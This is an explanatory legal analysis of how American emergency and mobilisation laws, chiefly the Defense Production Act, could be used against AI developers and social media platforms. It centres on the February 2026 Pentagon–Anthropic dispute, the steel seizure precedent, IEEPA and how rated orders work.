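# Government mobilisation powers over AI laboratories and social media companies

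## What mobilisation powers are and why they now concern AI companies

A mobilisation power is a legal power to make private firms, people or property serve national defence or an emergency response, with or without consent. Governments wrote most of these powers for wartime industries such as steel, aircraft, shipping and telegraph lines, but they still use them. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump invoked one to make the carmaker General Motors take on government contracts for ventilators. In February 2026 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the same law against Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose.

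The same Claude model can write software for a bank and analyse intelligence for the Pentagon, and nobody drafted the emergency laws with such a general-purpose product in mind. Social media platforms pose a related problem, since a government in a crisis may want to reach the public through them or stop others from doing so.

Mobilisation differs from other ways governments get what they want from companies, some of which also involve compulsion. Ordinary regulation sets standing rules for everyone in a trade. A safety regulator can require a car maker to fit seat belts in the cars it chooses to sell, but cannot order it to build ventilators. In voluntary procurement, the state is a customer and the seller can refuse. Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon began this way, with a contract whose limits the Pentagon accepted. Export controls can block a sale but do not oblige anyone to make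 one, as with the licence the United States requires for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nationalisation transfers ownership to the state, usually permanently, as when Britain took over its coal mines in 1947. A firm under a mobilisation order still belongs to its shareholders, and the government normally pays for what it takes. These distinctions are less clear in practice, because a large enough customer can turn a negotiation into something close to an order.

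The main American mobilisation law is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which President Truman signed in 1950 amid concern about supplies for the Korean War. It lets the president shape private industry in the interest of national defence, and presidents have also used it for natural disasters and public health. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the three of its original seven titles that remain in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, so a president can invoke the DPA by spending money, without compelling anyone. Title VII contains definitions, rules for voluntary agreements with industry and a power to gather information. The lapsed titles included powers to requisition property and to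 control wages and prices. Most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, under an extension printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that became law in September. The Act is in regular use. Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reports that the president turned to it in October after determining that energy shortfalls put national defence at risk.

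### The dispute of February 2026

The dispute grew out of a change in purchasing policy. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The memorandum gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis from the week of the dispute. This language conflicted with Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that limit what customers may do with its model. The policy ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved.

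Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, it could lose its government business. Officials also raised the DPA and a supply chain risk designation. The designation is a finding that a supplier threatens the security of government systems, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts.

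The Pentagon's first reason was speed. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements that slow the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The department had just launched a platform meant to give 3 million personnel access to commercial models. For an organisation of that size, one standard clause is easier to manage than a different list of forbidden uses from every supplier.

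The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post on 26 February that the department would let no company dictate terms for its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). This argument has force whatever one thinks of the two limits, because Congress and the voters can hold a defence secretary to account for a bad decision but have no comparable hold over a software supplier's executives. Parnell also said that unrestricted access would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". A commander who relies on a tool has an interest in knowing that its maker cannot object during an operation. Fortune (2026) noted, however, that neither Parnell nor other officials had explained in detail how they wanted to use the technology.

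PBS reported that Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He called such surveillance illegal. On this view, the law already sets the necessary limits and a supplier should not add its own.

Anthropic answered the same day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that military decisions belong to the government and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. The military was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and to the company's knowledge the two limits had not hindered that work. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing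 and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable AI system can combine them into a picture of every person's whole life.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower and mostly technical. He said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models (those at or near the highest capability now available) are not reliable enough to run them, and that the oversight they would need does not exist. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. A commentator quoted in Fortune, who had been less sympathetic to Google in a similar dispute in 2018, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and thought language models were not ready for national security settings, especially fully autonomous weapons.

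The two sides disagreed less about what the military should do next than about what "lawful" covers and who may add further limits. If Parnell was right that mass surveillance is illegal, a clause against it would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But Amodei's example of purchased data describes something that agencies may lawfully do now. The gap between the law and Anthropic's limits is wider for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's main restraint on them is its own policy directive, which it can rewrite. An "any lawful use" clause would permit different uses after each such change, whereas a specific limit in Anthropic's contract would remain the same, as the company wanted and the Pentagon opposed.

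Amodei also called the two threats contradictory, since one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security, and Rozenshtein found them hard to reconcile. They may be less contradictory than they sound, because a government that depends on a supplier it distrusts has reason both to compel the supplier to cooperate and to get rid of it, though it can hardly do both at once.

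Anthropic held to its limits, and the Pentagon dropped the DPA threat and instead designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" and a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). The company argued that it could apply only to the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, and has since challenged the designation in court. The Pentagon never issued a DPA order, so no judge had to decide whether the Act would have supported one.

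### What a state can demand

The Pentagon's demand was one of several that a government can make of a technology company. They run roughly from mild to severe:

- Sell to us first. The company supplies its usual product on its usual terms, and the government goes to the head of the queue. For an AI developer this would mean priority on its servers when there is not enough capacity for everyone. Rozenshtein describes such orders as the DPA's workhorse, in regular use for defence purchases that include software.
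- Accept our contract. A company that would prefer not to deal with the government, or not on the terms offered, has to do so anyway.
- Change the product. A developer might have to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks, and a platform might have to alter how it ranks posts.
- Show us your research. In 2023 President Biden used the DPA to make AI companies report on their training runs, their safety tests and their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. President Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term.
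- Keep it secret. American inventors who apply for a patent can already receive an order not to publish. The equivalent for an AI laboratory might cover a research paper or the release of a model.
- Hand over control. The state runs the company itself, or takes the weights, which are enough to run the model without its maker. Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court held that he had no authority to do it.

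The ranking is approximate, because each kind of demand comes in lighter and heavier versions. Biden's reporting duty was much lighter than a forced contract, and Rozenshtein calls the step from that duty to a Title I threat "an enormous escalation". An order to disclose an unpublished training method would be heavier than the reporting duty, since a competitor who learned of the method could copy it.

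It was never entirely clear where on this list the Pentagon's demand fell. Officials might have wanted Anthropic to strike the two limits from its contract and leave Claude as it was, or to supply a version of Claude without its built-in safety limits. Grantham-Philips reported both possibilities in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Rozenshtein thought the contract change more likely. The difference matters a great deal in law because the government's claim to compel a company weakens as the demand moves further from the product the company already sells.

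### Why laws built for factories fit badly

Mobilisation laws are best suited to shortages. Copper used for shell casings cannot also be used for kettles, so somebody has to decide who gets it. The American government did this for copper and aluminium during the Korean War. Title I of the DPA still reflects this purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must make a finding that a material is "scarce and critical". An AI model is not scarce in this sense, because copying its weights costs almost nothing. The chips that run the model can run short, and an order for priority on a company's servers would look much like an order for steel. But in February 2026 the Pentagon already had Claude on its classified networks. It lacked permission for some uses, and a rationing law is an odd tool for getting permission.

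Unlike tanks, AI models are also hard to separate into military and civilian products. The same ability to find flaws in software will help a hospital repair its network and help an intelligence agency break into someone else's. An order aimed at the military use may therefore affect the product that everybody else relies on. Companies can separate the two to some extent, and Anthropic had already built custom models for national security customers. Whether a government may demand a special version that the company does not want to make is a harder question than whether it may buy the ordinary one.

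AI also differs from steel in that its developers make choices about acceptable use, writing some into contracts and training others into the model itself. A government that orders a developer to drop those choices is overruling a judgement about safety or ethics, which is quite different from changing a delivery date. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told Grantham-Philips that no government had yet used the DPA to make a company supply something the company itself considered unsafe, or to rewrite the terms on which it serves customers. The lack of a precedent leaves open what the Act permits, and it meant that both sides in February had very little case law to support their arguments.

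Much of an AI laboratory's value lies in its research, which is harder for an official to inspect than a factory's machines. This research includes training methods, experimental results and plans that only a few employees may fully understand. The state can reduce the value of the research by forcing the company to disclose it, even if the company keeps all its property. Seizing the property does not guarantee that the state gets this value either, because researchers can resign. The government could keep using seized model weights, but they would not give it the next model.

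The old laws can still apply to AI developers, though they are a poor fit for particular demands. The DPA's wording on services is broad, and Rozenshtein points out that Biden's reporting order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

The mismatch is larger for social media platforms. A government rarely needs to requisition a platform's service, since any ministry can open an account. In an emergency, it may want the platform to show people its warnings first, or to remove a rumour or an enemy's propaganda. Both mean interfering with what users say and how the company arranges it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court recognised that some of this arranging is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle goes. Unlike past orders to ration copper, a US order to a platform would run into free speech law almost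 at once.

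## When an emergency power can be used on a technology company

A president who wants to mobilise an AI developer needs a law that authorises the order, and facts that bring the company within that law. American courts have enforced the first requirement strictly. Even during the Korean War, they blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because no law authorised it. They have been more deferential about the facts, and a president who declares that something matters to national defence seldom has to prove it in court.

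### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951 the American steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract. A federal wage board could not settle the dispute, and the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon they used contained steel. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

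The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the Court's opinion, found no authority for the president's action in acts of Congress or in the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, including the DPA, which still had a requisition title. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions, and called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also voted down a proposed power to seize plants in labour disputes. Black held that Truman's position as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep production going, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

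Later courts have leaned more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He knew the other side of the argument, because as attorney general in 1941 he had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in California. Jackson thought that a president's power depends on where Congress stands, and he described three situations:

- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges a seizure carries a heavy burden.
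- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Authority is then at its lowest, and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson classed the steel seizure as an act against the will of Congress, because Congress had passed laws about taking industrial property and Truman had bypassed them. He was particularly alarmed by the government's argument that Truman, by sending troops to Korea on his own authority, had gained the power to seize the mills that supplied them. On that reasoning, a president could increase his control of the domestic economy by sending troops to fight abroad.

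### Seizing an AI laboratory

Suppose a president orders the defence secretary to take possession of an AI laboratory, including its data centres and model weights, because the company has refused some military uses. Like Truman, the president cites national security but no particular statute.

The requisition title that Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome ended on 30 June 1953, according to notes in the official text of Congress's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), and Congress formally repealed it in 2009. The Act still includes a power to allocate materials, services and facilities among users, but no express power to take over a company.

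Congress created a broad power to requisition property, let it expire within three years and later repealed it, while keeping narrower powers to seize plants that refuse government orders. Justice Jackson inferred from a similar set of seizure laws that Congress had not left the question open. A presidential order to seize a laboratory without statutory authority would probably fail for the same reason. A government lawyer could still argue that the order falls in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, because letting a power lapse does not prohibit it.

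The president would do better to use one of the narrower powers. Section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president, acting through the head of any department, may then order a person or manufacturing industry to supply necessary products of a type it usually makes or could make, ahead of its other customers. If a company refuses, or will not sell at a price that the department head considers reasonable, the president may take immediate possession of its plant. Refusal is also a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Congress would have authorised a seizure that followed these steps, so it would be among the acts for which Jackson thought presidential authority was greatest.

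The company's best defence would then be the section's industrial-era wording. The government would have to persuade a judge that a data centre is a "plant" for "manufacturing" and that access to an AI model is among the "necessary supplies for the armed forces". A judge might accept the point about supplies fairly easily, because armies now depend on software much as they depend on fuel, but the point about the plant would be harder to prove. The section also doesn't define war, so it is unclear whether the fighting with Iran that began at the end of February 2026, within days of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, would have been enough to trigger it. Unlike the DPA, the section has no expiry date.

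Jackson cited another such power, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force and does not require a war. It covers articles and materials for the armed forces, so a court would again have to decide whether a model that runs on the company's own servers is an article.

The government would have to pay for a lawful seizure. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars it from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and section 4882 entitles the owner of a seized plant to "a fair and just rental". During the Second World War, the army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for the value of their customer routes as well as for the use of the building and machines. On that principle, a laboratory could claim for customers it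 lost to rivals while the government was in charge.

Compensation is harder to calculate for model weights than for a data centre, for which a court could work out a fair rent from the market price of server time. The government could copy the weights, leave the originals with the company and say that it had taken very little. The company would reply that its weights are valuable largely because nobody else has them. It could cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. The court could not get a price from either argument, and it would have few sales to compare because developers seldom sell the weights of their best models.

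A company may find it harder to get compensation for an unlawful seizure than for a lawful one. In *Youngstown*, Justice Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether a company could recover anything when officials had taken its property without authority. That doubt was one reason the Court decided the steel companies' case at once instead of leaving them to sue for damages later.

Delay in the courts would be even more dangerous for an AI company, because the government could copy its model weights within days of taking possession, and no judge could be sure afterwards that every copy had been deleted. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him. When courts ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in 2025, they paused their own rulings, and the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research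 Service, 2026).

The government can also buy a stake in a company. In 2025 the Defense Department announced a 15 per cent stake, worth $400 million, in the rare-earth mining firm MP Materials, and stakes in other firms followed. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, argues that the department never stated a legal basis for these investments and that the likely ones are inadequate. But a company that has agreed to sell its shares has little reason to sue, so if an AI developer made such a deal, a court might never rule on its legality.

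### Declared emergencies and the tariff ruling

Jackson refused to invent emergency powers partly because Congress had already supplied so many. In 1939 the attorney general counted ninety-nine statutes that gave the president extra authority in a war or emergency. Since 1976 the National Emergencies Act has governed how a president declares an emergency, though it does not define the term. The president must specify which statutory powers the declaration activates and must renew it every year. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so this usually takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

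An emergency declaration lets the president use powers already set out in other statutes, most often the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which is the legal basis for most American sanctions. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. Once the president has declared an emergency over such a threat, he can block, regulate or compel transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

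IEEPA's power to "compel" applies only to transactions with a foreign element, which limits a president's ability to use it to give orders to an AI company. A president could plausibly use it to stop a laboratory from serving customers in a hostile country. An order to work for the American military would be harder to justify, because that is a transaction between Americans. The government might argue that the company's foreign shareholders are enough, since IEEPA covers "any interest", but that reading would extend the power to almost every large American company.

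The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also protects platforms by exempting personal communications and informational materials. In 2020 two federal courts relied on those exemptions to block Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video platform.

Trump's tariffs put a broader reading of IEEPA before the Supreme Court. After declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, he set tariffs on goods from nearly every country, which at one point reached 145 per cent on most Chinese imports. He argued that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation authorised them. On 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei, the Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that this power does not include a power to tax. The Court reasoned that Congress mentions duties when it means to authorise them, and that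 IEEPA's long list of powers does not mention any.

Chief Justice Roberts added an argument that matters more to AI companies. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of vast importance. The government wanted an exception for emergency statutes because Congress writes them to give the president flexibility. Roberts rejected the exception, quoting Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis. He reasoned that a statute about major problems does not grant every major power that its words could be stretched to cover. He also weighed against the government the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century.

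Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine was unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the text was enough. But a majority had already applied the doctrine to a different emergency statute in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when it struck down President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt. Lower courts therefore cannot treat emergency laws as exempt from it.

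The DPA's ordinary uses would survive this kind of challenge. The Act expressly authorises priority orders, and officials have issued them for decades, so an order for priority on a company's servers would raise no major question. The challenge would be stronger if a president used the Act's general language about allocating facilities to put officials in charge of a laboratory, or its language about accepting contracts to have a model retrained. Either would be a large power that no president had claimed under the Act in more than seventy years, and Roberts treated a similar lack of precedent as evidence against the tariffs.

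The government could answer that tariffs are a special case. Roberts said that his argument applied "with particular force" because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. Presidents, however, have some independent authority over national security, and Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the principal dissent, thought that Congress may well intend to give them wide latitude in that field. If all three dissenters took this view of the DPA, an AI company would need votes from at least two of the justices who declined to use the doctrine in 2026, and would have to persuade them with an argument about the ordinary meaning of the Act's words.

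### What counts as national defence

An order under the DPA must also serve "national defense", a requirement that leaves the president far more discretion. The U.S. Code defines the term to cover programmes for "military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", as well as emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

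Congress built up this definition over half a century, adding construction and stockpiling in 1953, space in 1970, preparedness for disasters in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. The 2003 addition is broad because critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose failure would gravely damage national security, which for this purpose includes the economy and public health. A hospital's computer network could qualify, and so could a cloud service or an AI model once enough hospitals and banks depended on it.

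The Act can also cover AI as a "critical technology", which means any technology that the president designates as essential to national defence. Before 2009, the definition covered technologies listed in certain official plans, and the president could add others that were emerging or "dual use". Now the president's designation is enough. Designating frontier models would not in itself oblige a developer to do anything, but it would make it hard for the developer to argue that the Act does not cover its product.

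Presidents have used the Act this broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* describes powers that now support the response to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies as well as to war. The ventilators ordered under the Act in 2020 were for patients in civilian hospitals. In May 2022, after a recall and the closure of a large factory had left American shops short of infant formula, Biden used the Act to make suppliers send ingredients to formula manufacturers before other customers. The order fits the Act's definition of national defense only through public health and emergency preparedness, though the shortage was real and a priority order was a sensible remedy.

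Oil looks like an easier case, since armies use it as fuel, the definition mentions energy, and a separate section of the U.S. Code (2023) designates energy as a strategic and critical material. In the October 2026 memorandum, Trump found that industry could not expand petroleum production and refining quickly enough without help, and he allowed federal funding for wells, pipelines and storage. The war with Iran and Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries had driven up fuel prices, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026). But the United States was already the world's largest producer of crude oil, and the memorandum came twelve days before congressional elections in which high fuel prices threatened the president's party. On the same day, the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries and listed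 lower prices for families among its aims.

Trump had laid the legal groundwork in April with the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). It waived the conditions that the DPA normally places on such spending, citing an energy emergency that he had declared on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and more than a year before the fighting with Iran. He signed similar memos on coal power and natural gas. A White House official said the Energy Department needed the memos to spend money from the previous year's budget law, according to Axios' *Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply* (2026). The finding about national defence was therefore at least partly a way to release funds.

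Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The complaint is fair, although Congress did much of the expanding. One surprising result, which Farber (2026) describes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, is that the law treats renewable energy as a national defence priority. Biden acted on this in 2022 when he invoked the Act for solar panels and heat pumps.

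The oil memorandum offers money without compelling anyone to act. A company that wants a subsidy will not go to court to argue that its product is unrelated to defence, so judges have had few chances to rule on the limits of the definition. The same definition applies to compulsory orders, so an AI company that challenged an order on this ground would be arguing against decades of practice that hardly anyone had contested.

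### Three tests for a general-purpose technology

The statutory definition excludes so little that a useful limit has to come from another test. That test could be what a technology can do, whether the country is at war or in a declared emergency, or how somebody intends to use the technology. The table applies these three tests to a model that finds flaws in software, a platform's recommendation algorithm (which decides what each user sees), and a university paper that describes a cheaper way to train AI models.

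| Test | Flaw-finding model | Recommendation algorithm | University paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| War or declared emergency | Covered while it lasts | Covered while it lasts | Covered while it lasts |
| Government's intended use | Covered for defending military networks | Covered for disaster warnings | Covered for training a military model, but not for keeping the method from rivals |

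**Capability.** Biden's 2023 reporting order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers could easily tell whether a model exceeded the threshold, but as training methods improved, they could get the same capability from less computing. The threshold ended when Trump repealed the order. A 2026 order on government access to models before their release relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capability, which is closer to what worries officials and can catch a small specialised model that a computing threshold would miss. However, a developer that cannot see the benchmark may not know whether its model is covered.

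A test based on cyber capability would cover too much, even if it measured that capability perfectly, because it would include models that customers use only to repair their own networks. It would also miss recommendation algorithms, which cannot break into a network but influence what millions of people see on their phones, and a government may care a great deal about that in wartime. Nor would it cover a university paper, even if the method in the paper might let a hostile state halve the cost of training a model to find security flaws.

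**War or declared emergency.** Section 4882 and IEEPA both depend on whether the country is at war or in a declared emergency. A declaration has the advantage of being public and dated. Once a war begins, though, the test alone covers all three examples, including a paper by a professor who has never worked with the military. A public university could not claim an exemption as a non-business, because the DPA's definition of a "person" includes state agencies. In peacetime the test covers too little. If the model discovered a dangerous flaw in the control systems of water utilities, the government would have no power to prioritise the repair until somebody declared an emergency.

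In practice, a president would declare an emergency or use one already in force. Dozens are still in force, so requiring an emergency limits the president very little unless the order must address the emergency that justifies it. The petroleum determination shows how loose that connection can be. It relied on an emergency declared in January 2025 to support spending that officials defended in late 2026 partly by citing retail fuel prices.

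**Intended use.** The test should depend on the government's intended use of a product, not the developer's. If the developer's intention counted, a flaw-finding model built to protect banks would fall outside the test however much the military needed it, and any company could avoid the power by calling its product civilian. The government's intention could cover almost anything, because armed forces also buy office software and food, but requiring officials to name the programme would give a judge something to check. This is also closer to how priority orders already work, since officials issue them for particular approved programmes. The flaw-finding model would be covered for work on military networks but not for cutting costs at the tax office.

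The recommendation algorithm is a harder case. An order to show flood warnings to people in a flooded town is plainly emergency preparedness. But a defence ministry could name a programme for keeping up public support for a war, and that would also pass the test, so the main protection would have to come from free speech law. The test can also exclude an order the government wants, as with the university paper. A government that wants to train its own model with the new method has a use for the paper, but one that only wants to keep the method from a rival does not, and would need a secrecy law instead.

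## Orders to supply: priority, forced contracts and allocation

An order requiring an AI developer to supply the government would rest on one sentence of the Defense Production Act (DPA), section 4511(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It gives the president three powers: to put government work ahead of other work, to make a company accept that work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities among users. Since the Korean War, officials have used the first power constantly, the second occasionally, and the third hardly at all. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 concerned the terms of use rather than the priority of government orders, so it would have needed one of the two less-used powers.

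### What section 4511(a) allows

The first clause of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require that contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over any others. The Defense Department has put the number of priority orders at about 300,000 a year, most for routine purchases. The clause excludes employment contracts, so an official could use it to put the army's order ahead of a bank's but not to keep a researcher from resigning.

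The first clause also lets the president require "any person he finds to be capable" of the work to accept it. This helps the government, because "capable" covers work a company could do as well as work it usually does. But the president may compel acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority". That wording suggests that Congress wanted to stop firms from avoiding the priority requirement by declining orders, not to create a general duty to do business with the state.

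It is hard to count how often officials have forced a contract on an unwilling company, because every priority order carries a duty to accept it and most suppliers want the business. The clearest case was in January 2001, when a large Californian utility was close to bankruptcy. President Clinton used the DPA and a natural gas statute to make suppliers keep selling it gas, although they feared the utility could not pay, and President Bush briefly extended the order. The ventilator order of March 2020 went further in one respect, because General Motors had never made ventilators, but the company had already begun work on them with a specialist manufacturer and did not challenge the order.

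The second clause lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" and to such extent as he thinks necessary or appropriate. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented that officials have barely used this power since rationing metals in the Korean War. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that executive branch lawyers "sneak" such broad language into legislation "when no one is watching". But in April 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to hold back exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves.

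Congress added "services" to the allocation clause in 1991. Before then the clause covered materials and facilities, and a lawyer would have struggled to argue that it included access to a model running on its developer's own servers.

The Act's scarcity requirement applies only when the president wants to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on Title I generally. To exercise that control, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market. President Trump made this finding for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020. An order for part of one developer's computing capacity would not control the general distribution of anything,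 so it would not require this finding.

### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department runs most of the system under Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and has authorised the Defense Department to place military orders directly. A priority order, known as a "rated" order, carries one of two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated work, and a DX order goes ahead of both unrated work and DO orders. The defence secretary or his deputy reserves the DX rating for a short list of programmes, such as nuclear missiles. A valid order also needs a delivery date, a signature and a statement that it is a rated order. A threat made in a meeting, like Hegseth's in February, has none of these and so creates no duty under the rules.

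The company then has a fixed time to reply. GE Aerospace's *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012), a notice to the engine maker's suppliers, gives them 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and requires written reasons for any rejection. Orders for emergency preparedness can set limits of a few hours, while Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to reply.

A company that cannot deliver by the required date must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse an order outright on any of the grounds in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019):

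- The buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself. This ground does not apply to the US government.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department order under the DPA or related laws.

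The own-use ground could matter a good deal to AI laboratories, which often keep their most capable models in-house for months. A developer could refuse an order for an experimental model that only its own staff used. But if it had sold outside access in the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it had sold, whichever was greater. Even a small paid trial could therefore weaken its right to refuse.

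The rule, in the version FEMA publishes, has two qualifications. A supplier may not discriminate among customers, and the grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The second qualification lets the Commerce Department remove any of these grounds for a particular order. A defence secretary who wanted to override a refusal would therefore need Commerce's agreement first, although that is a modest obstacle when both secretaries answer to the same president.

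Other departments have their own versions of the rule, and the differences in wording can matter. The Transportation Department's rules (eCFR) let a company refuse a service that is "not capable of being performed". That wording would not excuse a bus operator that could run a route but has chosen not to. If Commerce adopted it, an AI developer could no longer refuse a service merely because it had decided not to offer it.

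Anyone who wilfully disobeys a rated order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, but its executives would also risk prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied the injunction would be in contempt. According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI, expects that a developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order.

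Section 4557 of the Act protects a company from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection matters most when an order delays deliveries to other customers. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military work had taken priority, often after informal requests from officials. A jury found for the airline, but in 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the verdict and held that informal priorities could excuse the delay as well as formal ones.

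The Act does not promise that the government will pay if the protection fails. In the 1960s, chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the government, using a formula it prescribed. Two of them later paid to settle veterans' claims and sought reimbursement, arguing that the Act had compelled them to supply the herbicide. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) because a legal defence against liability is not a promise to cover the cost. A developer forced to supply a model for a use it considered dangerous would have reason to ask for a separate indemnity before signing.

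### A rated order for 30,000 chips

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 AI chips and has committed 80,000 to customers without rated orders. The Pentagon then places a DO order for the use of 30,000 chips. The developer assigns its 20,000 free chips first and takes the other 10,000 from its customers, who lose 12.5 per cent of the capacity they were promised.

The rules let the developer decide which customers lose capacity. It could cut every customer's share by an eighth or drop one large customer, and a hospital would have no better claim than a video game company unless the hospital had its own rated order. The developer could also slow the service for everyone, which a copper merchant could not do. In a real laboratory, the 20,000 "free" chips would probably be training the next model, so the order might delay research before it affected any customer.

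The difference between the two ratings matters when the developer has other government orders. Suppose 75,000 of the 80,000 committed chips already serve DO orders from other agencies. A new DO order cannot displace those, so the developer can offer only 25,000 chips and must propose a later date for the remaining 5,000. A DX order could take those 5,000 from the other agencies.

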